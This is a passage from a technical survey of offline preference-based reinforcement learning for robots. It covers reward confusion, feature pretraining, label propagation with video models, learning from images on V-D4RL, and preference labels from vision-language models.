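If a few of the recordings show one of the two features without the other, labels for those cases are especially valuable. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid tasks to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. When a recorded agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may favor calm water itself, and the policy may learn to stand still anywhere.

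The method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the next trajectory whose rank should be most informative about the reward model, then finds its place by asking a person to compare it with trajectories already in the list. Placing a trajectory among 15 others takes about four comparisons and gives a preference between it and each of the 15. In a task with lava, the resulting policies averaged a return of 17.7, against 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because fewer training runs settled on the wrong feature. The gains in two other tasks were small, and with five runs per task the statistical evidence is weak. One wrong answer can also misplace a trajectory and produce many wrong preferences. If calm water and the goal always occurred together in the recordings, no choice of questions could show which of the two people prefer.

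Asking for a reason is another way to get more from each answer. ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses a frozen language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where a trained network represents segments. It splits each segment's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Suppose the part along the direction is 2 for segment A and 0 for segment B, and the remainders are 3 and 1. If the person prefers A, the method applies the usual Bradley–Terry loss to 2 and 0 alone, so that the parts along the direction must account for the preference without the remainders. It also adds a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4, which pushes the remainders together so that they carry no information about the preference.

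With image inputs and swapped colours, a reward model trained with reasons on all four cube tasks was right in 96% to 100% of comparisons, compared with 53% to 87% for joint training without reasons. People would not have to explain every answer. In a test with state inputs, a model given reasons for a quarter of the comparisons reached 78% accuracy on picking up the larger cube, compared with 54% for the standard model.

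These results depend on which tasks were combined. The larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so the combined data contained evidence that colour did not determine the preference. The shared reason helped the network connect the tasks and use that evidence. If the larger cube had been red in all four, the loss would not have stopped the network from representing redness along the direction for "larger". With only two tasks, accuracy on picking up the cube was 71%. A program supplied every reason and label, whereas people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered.

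### Learning features before using labels

A network can also learn useful features from the unlabelled recordings first, so that the labels are needed only to learn which combination of those features people prefer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduces one such method, FB-PbRL, which learns features that describe where actions lead.

The algorithm starts from the successor measure, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) defines as the expected discounted time that a policy will spend in each set of states and actions after a given first step. Suppose that after turning left, a robot is expected to spend 2 units of discounted time in the kitchen, 5 in the hall and 3 at the front door. If the only reward is 1 per step at the door, the value of turning left is 3, and if the kitchen gives that reward instead, the value is 2. The three times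 don't depend on the reward, so the algorithm can learn them without labels.

Storing a time for every possible destination is impractical in a large task. The method therefore approximates the successor measure as a product of two lists of numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

The backward features B describe the destination s′, and the forward features F describe where action a leads from state s when the policy is pursuing a task with the code z. The steps are as follows:

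1. Train F, B and a policy on unlabelled recordings, for many random codes z.
2. Average the features B over each labelled segment, which gives a vector b₊ for the preferred segment and b₋ for the rejected one.
3. Search for the code z that minimises −log logistic(z · b₊ − z · b₋).
4. Run the policy with this code. It chooses actions with a high estimated value, F(s, a, z) · z.

Step 3 is the Bradley–Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. For example, if b₊ = (0.8, 0.1) and b₋ = (0.2, 0.3), the code (1, 0) gives the label a probability of 65% and the code (0, 1) gives it 45%. The search is over at most a few hundred numbers, and while the features stay fixed, the loss is convex in z and so has no poor local minima. The full method fine-tunes F, B and the policy along with the code.

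They tested it on recordings from programs that had explored four simulated environments without any task. The table shows average returns with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task.

| Environment | OPRL | Search for a code only | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running "cheetah" | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving between four rooms | 338 | 69 | 571 |

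In a separate test with the four-legged robot, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. The features seem to account for much of the advantage. When the researchers kept the same pretraining but used an ordinary fitted reward during fine-tuning, the averages for the first three environments were 537, 601 and 714, well above OPRL's. But FB-PbRL also trains its policy differently from OPRL, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features.

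The method still depends on coverage. The full method averaged a return of 6 for the room that the exploring program rarely entered and 927 for the best-covered room. The reward must also be close to a weighted sum of the learned features. If pretraining leaves out something that people care about, no code can express it, although fine-tuning may partly repair this.

The inputs in the four test environments were states of 4 to 78 numbers, not camera images. Images would make the first step harder, because features that predict the future may describe moving shadows in as much detail as the robot. Even good features would not separate size from colour if the two always varied together in the labelled recordings.

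### Spreading ten labels with a video model

Large video models have already learned features from vast numbers of clips. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim et al., 2026) uses one to extend a few labels to many unlabelled segments. The method, Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), passes every segment through a frozen model trained on videos of everyday human activity. Segments that show similar behaviour should end up close together in the model's feature space.

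The method then matches unlabelled segments to labelled ones by optimal transport, the cheapest way to move one set of masses onto another. Suppose a person prefers segment A to segment B, and we want to predict the preference between C and D. The distances in the feature space are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1 | 2 |
| B (rejected) | 5 | 3 |

Both C and D are closer to A than to B, so copying the label of the nearest segment would rate both as good and leave the pair undecided. In optimal transport, A and B each send half a unit of mass, C and D each receive half a unit, and the best matching has the smallest total mass times distance. Sending A's mass to C and B's to D gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, while the opposite matching gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5. The first total is smaller, so C corresponds to A and D to B, and the method predicts that the person would prefer C.

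The strength of the prediction is

(mass from A to C) × (mass from B to D) − (mass from A to D) × (mass from B to C),

divided by its largest possible value. Here it is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The algorithm that Luu and colleagues use spreads the mass a little to make the calculation faster. If 0.4 went to each cheaper match and 0.1 to each other one, the strength would be (0.16 − 0.01) / 0.25 = 0.6. With more labelled pairs, the method adds up their contributions. It discards weak predictions and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest together with the real labels.

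The researchers started with ten labelled pairs and considered 10,000 more for each locomotion dataset and 50,000 more for each robot-arm task. They trained all the policies below with IQL. Each figure is an average over four datasets, given as a normalized score for locomotion and a success rate for the robot arm.

| Reward used for training | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 50 | 51% |
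| Fitted to ten labels | 65 | 31% |
| VOTP | 93 | 68% |
| Fitted with correct labels for the extra pairs | 92 | 73% |
| True reward | 94 | 71% |

VOTP performed almost as well as the true reward in both groups. On the robot arm, training with the reward fitted to ten labels did worse than training with no reward, so more than half of VOTP's improvement over that fitted reward only recovers what IQL achieves without any information about the task. The predicted labels were right for 90% to 99% of the pairs in six of the seven datasets the researchers checked, but for only 67% on sweeping a puck into a hole. The method depends on how closely the video model's measure of similarity matches what people care about.

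In these simulations, the video model used images to spread the labels, but the reward model and policy still received the simulator's state. This was also the case in a test where the researchers changed the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled clips. Average success on two tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without changes, which shows that the labelling tolerates irrelevant variation. The test doesn't measure causal confusion, because the changes did not systematically accompany good or bad behaviour. If all ten preferred clips showed a red cube, the video model could treat other clips with red cubes as similar and spread the mistake to thousands of pairs.

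With labels from people, the average over seven datasets fell only from 79 to 76. Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with a policy that did use a camera. Its inputs were 512 features from the frozen video model and the gripper's position, speed and state. Given five human labels, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five for a reward fitted to the labels alone and two for behaviour cloning. With ten labels, it opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts, compared with five for the label-only reward and four for behaviour cloning. Differences this small over ten attempts could easily be due to chance.

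## Learning values and policies from images

Even if the reward model scores every recorded image as a person would, a policy with only a camera must still learn, from the same fixed recordings, what each image shows and which action leads to the best long-run result. The network's encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers called features. These features are largely given when the input is a state, but with images the algorithm has to learn them while it estimates values, and each task can disturb the other.

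### How value errors reach the encoder

DrQ+BC is a simple example. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, built it from an online algorithm for camera images by adding a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Its policy π maximises the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight on long-run value. The encoder learns only from the bootstrapped loss of the action-value function Q. The policy uses the resulting features but does not change them.

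Suppose image A shows a gripper around a drawer handle and image B shows it just beside the handle. The images differ in only a few pixels, but A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 0. An untrained encoder gives them almost the same features, so if both are equally common, the network assigns each a value of about 5. An earlier image, C, always leads to B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the training target for C is therefore 4.5 instead of 0. Training then changes the encoder so that C's features resemble those of images with a value of 4.5. Because all images share one encoder, this also changes the features of other images, including those used to compute the next round of targets.

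The wrong value would also spread backwards with state inputs, but the network would still receive the gripper's position as a separate number. A network trained on images has to learn to represent that position, and the error can affect whether it does so at all.

Training corrects some of these errors. If the recordings show the drawer opening after A and staying shut after B, the two images have different targets, and training gradually separates their features. But if no recording shows the robot pulling at B, the network may assign a high value to pulling there because B looks like A. An online policy would pull, the drawer would stay shut, and training on the new data would help the encoder distinguish the images. A fixed dataset never adds that data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps the value of the unrecorded pull out of its targets, but it can't train the encoder to distinguish the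 images either.

Lu and colleagues saw a related effect in Offline DV2, their second algorithm. It learns an encoder and a model of the environment together, then trains a policy on imagined rollouts, with a penalty where the predictions of several versions of the model differ. The original online version uses 15-step rollouts. Offline, five steps worked better, and using 15 lowered scores by an average of 16%. They attribute this to the lack of new data to correct errors in the imagined rollouts. Using only two steps lowered scores by 6%, probably because the policy depended too heavily on the recorded situations.

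Bootstrapping can also make a large network behave like a smaller one. Its last hidden layer might produce 256 features that vary in only a few independent ways, leaving too little capacity to tell situations apart. To avoid this, *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder to predict the direction of the recorded action before value learning, then freezes it and runs an ordinary offline method on its features. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead pretrains the value network itself.

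Zang and colleagues report large improvements on several benchmarks, including some with images. They also prove that, when the offline algorithm has a guarantee, using the frozen features weakens it only by the error in copying the recorded behaviour, but the theorem does not cover values estimated from those features. If the recorded robot treated red and blue cups alike, an encoder trained on its actions can discard colour, even if the reward depends on it. This is especially risky for preference learning, which often reuses old recordings to teach a preference that the recorded policies ignored. When the recorded actions were uniformly random, and so carried no information about the images, the method failed to improve on the recorded behaviour.

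### What a single image leaves out

Even a perfect encoder cannot recover information missing from the image. Suppose a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table in half the recordings and standing still in the other half, and a single frame looks the same in both. If the moving cup is worth 0 and the still cup 10, the best estimate for that frame is 5, which is wrong in both cases. Bootstrapping then uses this estimate to compute the values of earlier frames, including ones where the cup's motion was easy to infer.

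Supervised training has the same problem. If the recorded robot reached out to catch the moving cup and left the still one alone, a policy that learns the average action for each single frame will reach halfway. Stacking several frames shows the motion, and Offline DV2 carries information from one image to the next. But neither method helps if the arm has hidden the cup since the start of the recording.

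The choice of behaviour policy can make this worse. Lu and colleagues made their recordings with policies that had access to the simulator's state, then rendered what a camera would have seen. When they used a policy trained on images instead, every algorithm performed much better. They suggest that a policy with access to the state doesn't learn to avoid positions in which one part of the body hides another, because it doesn't rely on the camera. Recordings from a robot with extra sensors may therefore be harder to learn from than their quality suggests.

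### Contrastive preference learning with images

Because bootstrapping can damage the encoder, one alternative is to avoid value estimates. Qiu and colleagues argue for this when rewards are rare, because value estimates learned from limited data become too high in poorly covered situations. Hejna and colleagues also argued for avoiding them, using contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. They argued that earlier preference methods had mostly been limited to low-dimensional states because reinforcement learning is hard to scale to images, and that a supervised loss should scale better.

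To test this, Hejna and colleagues rendered their Meta-World recordings as 64-by-64-pixel images and trained two methods on them, CPL and IQL with a fitted reward. Both methods used the same type of encoder and random-shift augmentation, which moves each training image by a few pixels in a random direction. The dense and sparse sets of scripted regret labels were the same as before. The table gives success rates in per cent.

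| Task | CPL, dense | IQL, dense | CPL, sparse | IQL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 80.0 | 83.7 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Button press | 27.5 | 22.1 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Door open | 73.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| Drawer open | 80.3 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Plate slide | 57.3 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Sweep into | 68.3 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 72.5 |

With dense comparisons, CPL clearly led on four tasks, tied on sweeping and lost on bin picking. With sparse comparisons, the two methods performed about equally. IQL led on four tasks, mostly by very little, and CPL led on two. Each score averages three training runs and comes from the highest point on the learning curve, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

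In the image runs, CPL also had the advantage of more comparisons per batch. A batch of 32 pairs contains 64 segments, and the scripted scores rank all of them, so CPL could learn from up to 2,016 comparisons instead of 32. Hejna and colleagues found that this helped slightly on some tasks.

### Why the baseline improved

The comparison with the earlier state experiments is more surprising. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates were:

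| Method | States, dense | Images, dense | States, sparse | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 66.6 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| IQL with a fitted reward | 56.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Copying preferred segments | 51.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 53.9 |

IQL did better with images than with states, which suggests that learning values from images was not the main obstacle. CPL did slightly worse with images, so its lead over IQL shrank from 10 points to 3 with dense comparisons and from 5 points to less than 1 with sparse ones.

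Hejna and colleagues plausibly attribute IQL's improvement to augmentation, which they could not apply to states. If images can be shifted by up to four pixels in each direction, each image has 81 versions, all with the same correct value. The encoder is then less able to memorise individual images, so an error in one target is less likely to become tied to an accidental pattern of pixels. If this explanation is right, the state-based baseline was weak partly because it lacked a form of regularisation that images allow.

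But the experiment can't confirm this, because Hejna and colleagues do not report IQL's results on images without augmentation. The image runs also used twice as much dropout, smaller batches, fewer training steps and, for IQL, a third of the learning rate. Copying the preferred segments, which involves no value learning, also improved by about two points with images, so part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with learning values. IQL's large gain came mainly from the dense data. With sparse comparisons, its success rate rose on three tasks and fell on the other three.

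The test was also unusually easy for a method that learns values. Because the labels followed regret, the fitted reward approximated the optimal advantage, and Hejna and colleagues point out that looking one step ahead is then enough to find the best action. Bootstrapping errors matter most when value has to propagate back over many steps, which was hardly necessary here. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that value learning stops preference methods from scaling to images, but it doesn't show that value learning from images is easy in general. A harder test would use labels that depend only on the rewards inside each clip, though such labels would violate CPL's assumption that preferences follow regret.

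CPL's clearest advantage is simplicity. It trains one network with 2.1 million parameters, while IQL trains a reward model, two kinds of value function and a policy, with 9.6 million parameters in total. On one graphics card, 200,000 training steps took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with IQL.

### The memory cost of whole segments

The difference in running time is partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. CPL's loss depends on the sum of log-probabilities over a whole segment, so every update must process complete segments. One pair of 64-step segments contains 128 images, or about 1.6 million numbers at this resolution. A batch of 48 pairs, the size Hejna and colleagues used for sparse comparisons, contains 6,144 images.

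Bootstrapping needs only the current image and the next one. Lu and colleagues trained DrQ+BC on batches of 256 steps, or 512 images, a twelfth as many as in CPL's batches. Hejna and colleagues gave IQL the same large batches as CPL, although IQL didn't need them. This kept the data per update equal but made IQL slower than necessary.

The encoder's intermediate results take up most of the memory, while the raw images take up little. Training normally stores these results for every image until it has computed the loss and worked backwards through the network. If the encoder produces 100,000 intermediate numbers per image, at four bytes each, one pair of segments needs about 51 megabytes and a batch of 48 pairs about 2.5 gigabytes. Larger encoders and longer segments increase these amounts in proportion. Comparing two complete recordings of 250 steps would involve 500 images per pair.

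Hejna and colleagues list this memory use as a limitation of CPL, but more computation can reduce it. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−(1 − p) × α × (Σ₊ γᵗ ∇ log π − Σ₋ γᵗ ∇ log π),

where p is the predicted probability of the person's answer. Only p depends on all the images at once. A program can first compute p without storing the intermediate results, then process the images again in small groups and add up their gradients. This takes one extra pass through the network. Reward models have the same memory problem, since the Bradley–Terry loss also sums over segments, but they need to process whole segments only while fitting the reward. CPL needs them throughout preference training.

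### Images with known rewards

V-D4RL, a benchmark from Lu and colleagues, includes the true reward for every recorded step, which separates the difficulty of learning from images from the difficulty of learning a reward. Its results therefore don't involve human preferences, but they are evidence about learning from images when the reward is already known.

The benchmark has three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a humanoid with 21 joints. Most datasets contain 100,000 steps, often a tenth as many as the equivalent D4RL datasets, because images take up so much space. The "mixed" recordings come from the training history of a policy that reached moderate skill. Episodes don't end when a robot falls, so the data lack the length bias that let pessimistic algorithms do well on hopper recordings even with wrong rewards. A score of 100 on the benchmark's scale is the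 highest possible return.

| Recordings | Average return in the data | Behaviour cloning | DrQ+BC | Offline DV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed | 15 | 17 | 29 | 57 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 70 | 48 | 86 | 44 |
| Walker, expert | 97 | 92 | 68 | 5 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 19 | 25 | 45 | 62 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 71 | 58 | 51 | 10 |
| Cheetah, expert | 89 | 67 | 35 | 11 |
| Humanoid, mixed | 28 | 19 | 16 | 0 |
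| Humanoid, expert | 86 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Behaviour cloning and DrQ+BC use the same policy network and settings, but cloning trains the encoder on recorded actions, while DrQ+BC trains it on bootstrapped values. Cloning did much better on expert recordings. One likely reason is that an expert earns nearly the same high reward at every step, so all the images have similar values and the value loss does little to train the encoder to distinguish poses. DrQ+BC did better on the walker's and cheetah's mixed recordings, where values vary and many recorded actions are poor.

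More data narrowed the gap between DrQ+BC and cloning. With 500,000 steps of expert recordings, DrQ+BC rose from 68 to 94 on the walker and from 35 to 75 on the cheetah, while cloning rose from 92 to 95 and from 67 to 88. On the cheetah's medium-expert data, DrQ+BC overtook cloning, 79 to 70. A bootstrapped loss can therefore train a good encoder, but it seems to need more images than a supervised loss does.

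Supervised training isn't enough either. Cloning trained on the humanoid's expert recordings scored only 6, while the policy that made the recordings scored 86. Cloning doesn't use bootstrapping, so bootstrapping can't explain the low score. Because the humanoid has so many joints, small errors in reading the image or choosing an action can quickly take it to poses that the recordings don't show. CPL would face the same difficulty.

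V-D4RL doesn't show how much augmentation helps. DrQ+BC inherits augmentation from the online algorithm it is based on, and Lu and colleagues report no results without it. Hejna and colleagues use the effect of augmentation to explain their baseline's results, but neither set of experiments tests that effect directly in the offline setting.

### Coverage in image space

An image can be unfamiliar even when the robot's situation is familiar. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding visual distractions, such as different backgrounds and colours, to the cheetah's medium-expert recordings without changing the robot's movements or rewards. They trained DrQ+BC on a million steps, some with the original appearance and the rest with one altered appearance, then tested it on both and on altered appearances it had never seen. The table shows returns for the mildest distractions, with a column for each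 share of altered recordings in the training data.

| Appearance in the test | None altered | A quarter altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 73.9 | 72.3 | 4.2 |
| Altered, as in training | 0.5 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Altered, never seen | 1.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

When the appearance changed, the score of a policy trained only on the original appearance dropped from 79 to about 1, close to the score of 0.7 from random actions. Adding recordings with an altered appearance to the training data solved the problem for that appearance but hardly helped with others.

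Measured in states, coverage was the same in all of these tests. Measured in images, the concentrability coefficient is infinite for an unseen background, because the recordings never contain it. But this definition is too strict to be useful, since two camera images are almost never identical. What matters is whether the encoder φ gives a new image o features that it has also given to recorded images. We can write this as

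C_features = max over o, a of d(φ(o), a) / μ(φ(o), a),

where d and μ are the probabilities under the target policy and in the recordings. If the encoder ignores the background, this coefficient stays as small as it would be for states. If the background changes the features, it can be infinite. A small coefficient does not guarantee a good policy, however. An encoder that gave every image the same features would have excellent coverage and contain no information about what to do.

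Random shifts teach the encoder to ignore an object's exact position in the frame, but not to ignore a new background. Offline DV2 coped better than DrQ+BC with unseen appearances. When it was trained on random walker recordings with the original appearance, its score fell from 29 to 20 under mild distractions and to 11 under severe ones. Its encoder learns by reconstructing images, so Lu and colleagues examined its reconstructions of unfamiliar images. These often showed a background from the training data, but in many cases the walker's pose was right. When they trained on two altered appearances together, the reconstruction switched between them partway through an episode and the pose became confused. Reconstruction may still produce more robust features than bootstrapping, but Offline DV2 was trained on a different robot and much worse recordings than DrQ+BC.

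Pessimism works only if the algorithm can recognise unfamiliar images, and Offline DV2 often couldn't. Lu and colleagues took models trained on different walker recordings and tested them on images from a random policy. The model trained on random behaviour had an average uncertainty of 0.22 on these images. The model trained on expert behaviour averaged only 0.26, although the images should have been very unlike its training data. That was lower than the 0.34 from the model trained on medium recordings. A penalty based on these uncertainty estimates would do little to keep the policy near the expert data, which may explain why Offline DV2 scored so badly when trained on that data.

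*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Visual Distractions via Domain Adversarial Training* (Chang et al., 2024) changes how the encoder is trained. A second network learns to predict from the encoder's features which visual setting an image came from, and the encoder learns to produce features that prevent this. Chang et al. report better results than earlier methods under random distractions, on V-D4RL and on further locomotion tasks. The approach needs recordings from several visual settings. If those settings differ in behaviour as well as appearance, the encoder may discard information that matters.

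Images can also show changes that a state made up of joint angles leaves out, such as a longer leg. Lu and colleagues trained policies on walkers with four different leg lengths. DrQ+BC scored 91 both on those walkers and on two new lengths within their range, but 65 on lengths outside it. Behavioral cloning also fell, from 61 to 47, on the lengths outside the range, so the difficulty isn't specific to value learning.

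### Results since the original benchmark

The most recent broad comparison on V-D4RL appears to be from 2025, with no equivalent from 2026. It comes from Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Despite the name, their method uses no human preferences. It learns values from the true rewards by bootstrapping, along with a separate model of the recorded behaviour. It then draws two actions from the current policy and trains the policy towards

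log [π(a₁ | s) / π(a₂ | s)] = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) + (1/λ) log [b(a₁ | s) / b(a₂ | s)],

where b is the model of the recorded behaviour. With λ = 1, suppose a₁ is worth 1 more than a₂ but a₂ is four times as common in the recordings. The right-hand side is 1 − ln 4, or −0.39, so the policy should choose a₁ about 0.68 times as often as a₂. The "preference" is a score that the algorithm computes for its own actions.

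The table compares this method with the best score that any of the algorithms in the original benchmark reached on each dataset.

| Recordings | Best score in 2022 | Behavior preference regression, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed | 57 (Offline DV2) | 45 |
| Walker, medium | 47 (DrQ+BC) | 51 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 86 (DrQ+BC) | 97 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 62 (Offline DV2) | 45 |
| Cheetah, medium | 53 (DrQ+BC) | 55 |
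| Cheetah, medium-expert | 58 (cloning) | 63 |
| Humanoid, mixed | 19 (cloning) | 18 |
| Humanoid, medium | 14 (cloning) | 9 |
| Humanoid, medium-expert | 17 (cloning) | 13 |

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Offline DV2, which did much better on the mixed data for both the walker and the cheetah. Some of their baseline scores for the cheetah are also identical on the medium and medium-expert data, which looks like a copying error. Still, their method, with the same settings throughout, came close to or beat the best earlier score on most walker and cheetah datasets, and those earlier scores came from three different algorithms. The method learns values by bootstrapping, so this is further evidence that bootstrapping from images can work. No method in the comparison did well on the humanoid.

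Progress with images is harder to follow than with states because fewer researchers test on images. *Minari* (2026), a project that maintains offline datasets, describes D4RL as still the default benchmark in November 2026, and D4RL's standard locomotion tasks provide states rather than images. V-D4RL's mixed recordings would also be a useful test for preference learning because they cover varied behaviour, cloning does badly on them, and researchers could replace the true rewards with people's comparisons of the rendered clips.

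## Results on robots

Datasets from physical robots often contain many recordings but few human comparisons of them. Several research groups have therefore used a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text, to generate preference labels.

### Dressing an arm with machine labels

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, adapted an online method called RL-VLM-F to fixed recordings. Their system works as follows:

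1. Draw random pairs of single images from the recordings.
2. Ask a vision-language model to describe both images and compare how well they achieve a goal stated in words. Then give the model its own analysis and ask it to choose the first image, the second or neither.
3. Discard the undecided pairs and fit a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Score every recorded step with this reward and train a policy by implicit Q-learning (IQL).

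In the physical task, a robot arm pulls a sleeve up a person's arm to the shoulder. The recordings came from an earlier study with human participants and contained 485 attempts, including failures. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 image pairs. The reward model and the policy received point clouds (sets of three-dimensional points from a depth camera) because the state of cloth has no compact description. Training was fully offline.

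The researchers tested the policy trained on machine labels on a manikin's arm and on a second robot's arm, with 15 trials per arm, five for each of three garments. They compared it with a diffusion policy that copied the recordings. On the manikin, both policies covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, which pointed away from the body, the policy trained on machine labels covered 83%, compared with 32% for the diffusion policy. The diffusion policy kept pushing forward instead of following the forearm, and the garment often got stuck.

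This shows that machine labels can lead to a working policy on a physical robot. But nobody ran an IQL policy with an uninformative reward on the dressing task, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed. The simulated experiments did include this check. They reused labels that Gemini 1.0 Pro had produced for the original online method, and their policies took states as input. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

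| Task and recordings | True reward | Machine labels | Average reward everywhere | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, random | 99% | 91% | 19% | 4% |
| Drawer, medium | 95% | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| Drawer, expert | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Soccer, random | 30% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Soccer, medium | 19% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| Soccer, expert | 42% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

The labels helped a lot when the recorded behaviour was random and hardly at all otherwise. The dressing recordings came from a fairly competent policy, so they resemble the data in the rows where the labels made little difference.

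### Training the policy directly on machine labels

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLARE, which does not use a reward model. PLARE asks Gemini to compare two segments, given a description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of each. It then trains the policy on the answers with the loss from contrastive preference learning (CPL). Using 30 frames would make each query much slower, and even with three, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours.

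The simulated tests used four of the Meta-World datasets from the original CPL experiments. Gemini received rendered images, but the policies received states. The second column of the table gives the share of Gemini's labels that agreed with the scripted ones.

| Task | Labels correct | PLARE | IQL with a reward fitted to the same labels | CPL with scripted labels | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
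| Drawer open | 70% | 85% | 67% | 87% | 62% |
| Sweep into | 69% | 66% | 65% | 84% | 49% |
| Plate slide | 81% | 59% | 49% | 57% | 39% |
| Door open | 70% | 71% | 65% | 85% | 58% |

On average, PLARE succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for cloning and 78% for CPL with scripted labels. PLARE's labels, which were wrong 20% to 30% of the time, therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over cloning that correct labels gave. Accuracy alone did not determine how much the labels helped. They were equally accurate for the drawer and the door, but using them instead of scripted labels lowered success by 2 percentage points on the drawer and 14 on the door.

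PLARE's lead over the fitted reward is partly due to tuning. The researchers chose each task's dropout rate according to how well the resulting policies performed. With one rate for all tasks, PLARE's average is 69%. Leaving out the pairs that Gemini called ties mattered more, since including them lowered this average to 66%.

For the physical tests, Luu and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of a person controlling a robot arm from a keyboard, about 60% of them successful. Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs. The policy received features from a camera image and nine numbers describing the gripper, and all training was offline. Each method had ten trials at lifting a banana and ten at opening a drawer. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks. A reward based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, failed completely. Ten trials per task are too few to establish that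 direct training is better than fitting a reward.

### Can machine labels replace human ones?

The best argument for machine labels is that quantity can make up for random mistakes. A label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information if its errors are independent, so 10,000 such labels carry about as much information as 1,200 perfect ones. More labels don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

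Venkataraman and colleagues tested both kinds of error by reversing labels computed from the true reward. With random recordings of the drawer task, the policy still succeeded 99% of the time after they reversed a quarter of the labels at random. When they instead made reversals more likely for more similar pairs of states, the success rate fell to zero.

Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. If the better image wins 90% of comparisons, it still wins 70% after a quarter of the labels are reversed. But errors concentrated on similar images can reverse the ranking of neighbouring states, which the policy needs to distinguish a better next step from a worse one. Earlier work on RL-VLM-F found that vision-language models make more errors on similar states. Robustness to random errors also varies. On the medium drawer recordings, success was 52% with a quarter of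 the labels reversed, compared with 95% with the true reward.

In the dressing task, the camera angle caused some errors. GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and judged that the person was already dressed. It also missed slight progress early in an attempt, and once reported a hanger that was not there. The researchers then compared only images that were far enough apart in time. This makes the labels more reliable but gives the reward model no direct evidence about small steps.

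Machine labels also depend on how well the written instruction expresses what people want. PLARE's instruction for the sweeping task was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", so a person had already turned the goal into something close to a reward function. Someone watching a robot pull on a sleeve might prefer the gentler attempt without being told to look for gentleness, but still images contain little evidence about force or smoothness for a model to compare.

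Neither study asked people to label the same pairs, so we don't know how often the machine labels agreed with human judgement. Machine labels seem most suitable for goals that are easy to describe and visible in a few frames. Human comparisons would be harder to replace for preferences about how the robot moves.

### Pairwise losses for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the pot", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it to copy robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, for example, has seven billion parameters and expresses each command as seven tokens.

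*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was early to apply a pairwise loss to such a model. It uses the CPL loss without discounting and adds the reference policy from direct preference optimization, which here is the model after it has learned to copy demonstrations. The image and the instruction replace the state.

Because the loss adds up the log-probabilities of every action in an attempt, tiny changes to each action's probability can separate two attempts. An attempt of 70 steps contains 490 tokens. If training makes each token of the preferred attempt 1% more likely and each token of the rejected one 1% less likely, the logarithms of these changes add up to about 4.9 and −4.9. With a temperature α of 0.1, the model's predicted probability of the preference is already 73%.

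GRAPE uses no human comparisons. It produces its pairs in four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times on each task.
2. Have a vision-language model divide each attempt into stages, such as grasping and placing. Other models locate key points on the objects and write a cost function for each stage, which can penalise collisions or long paths.
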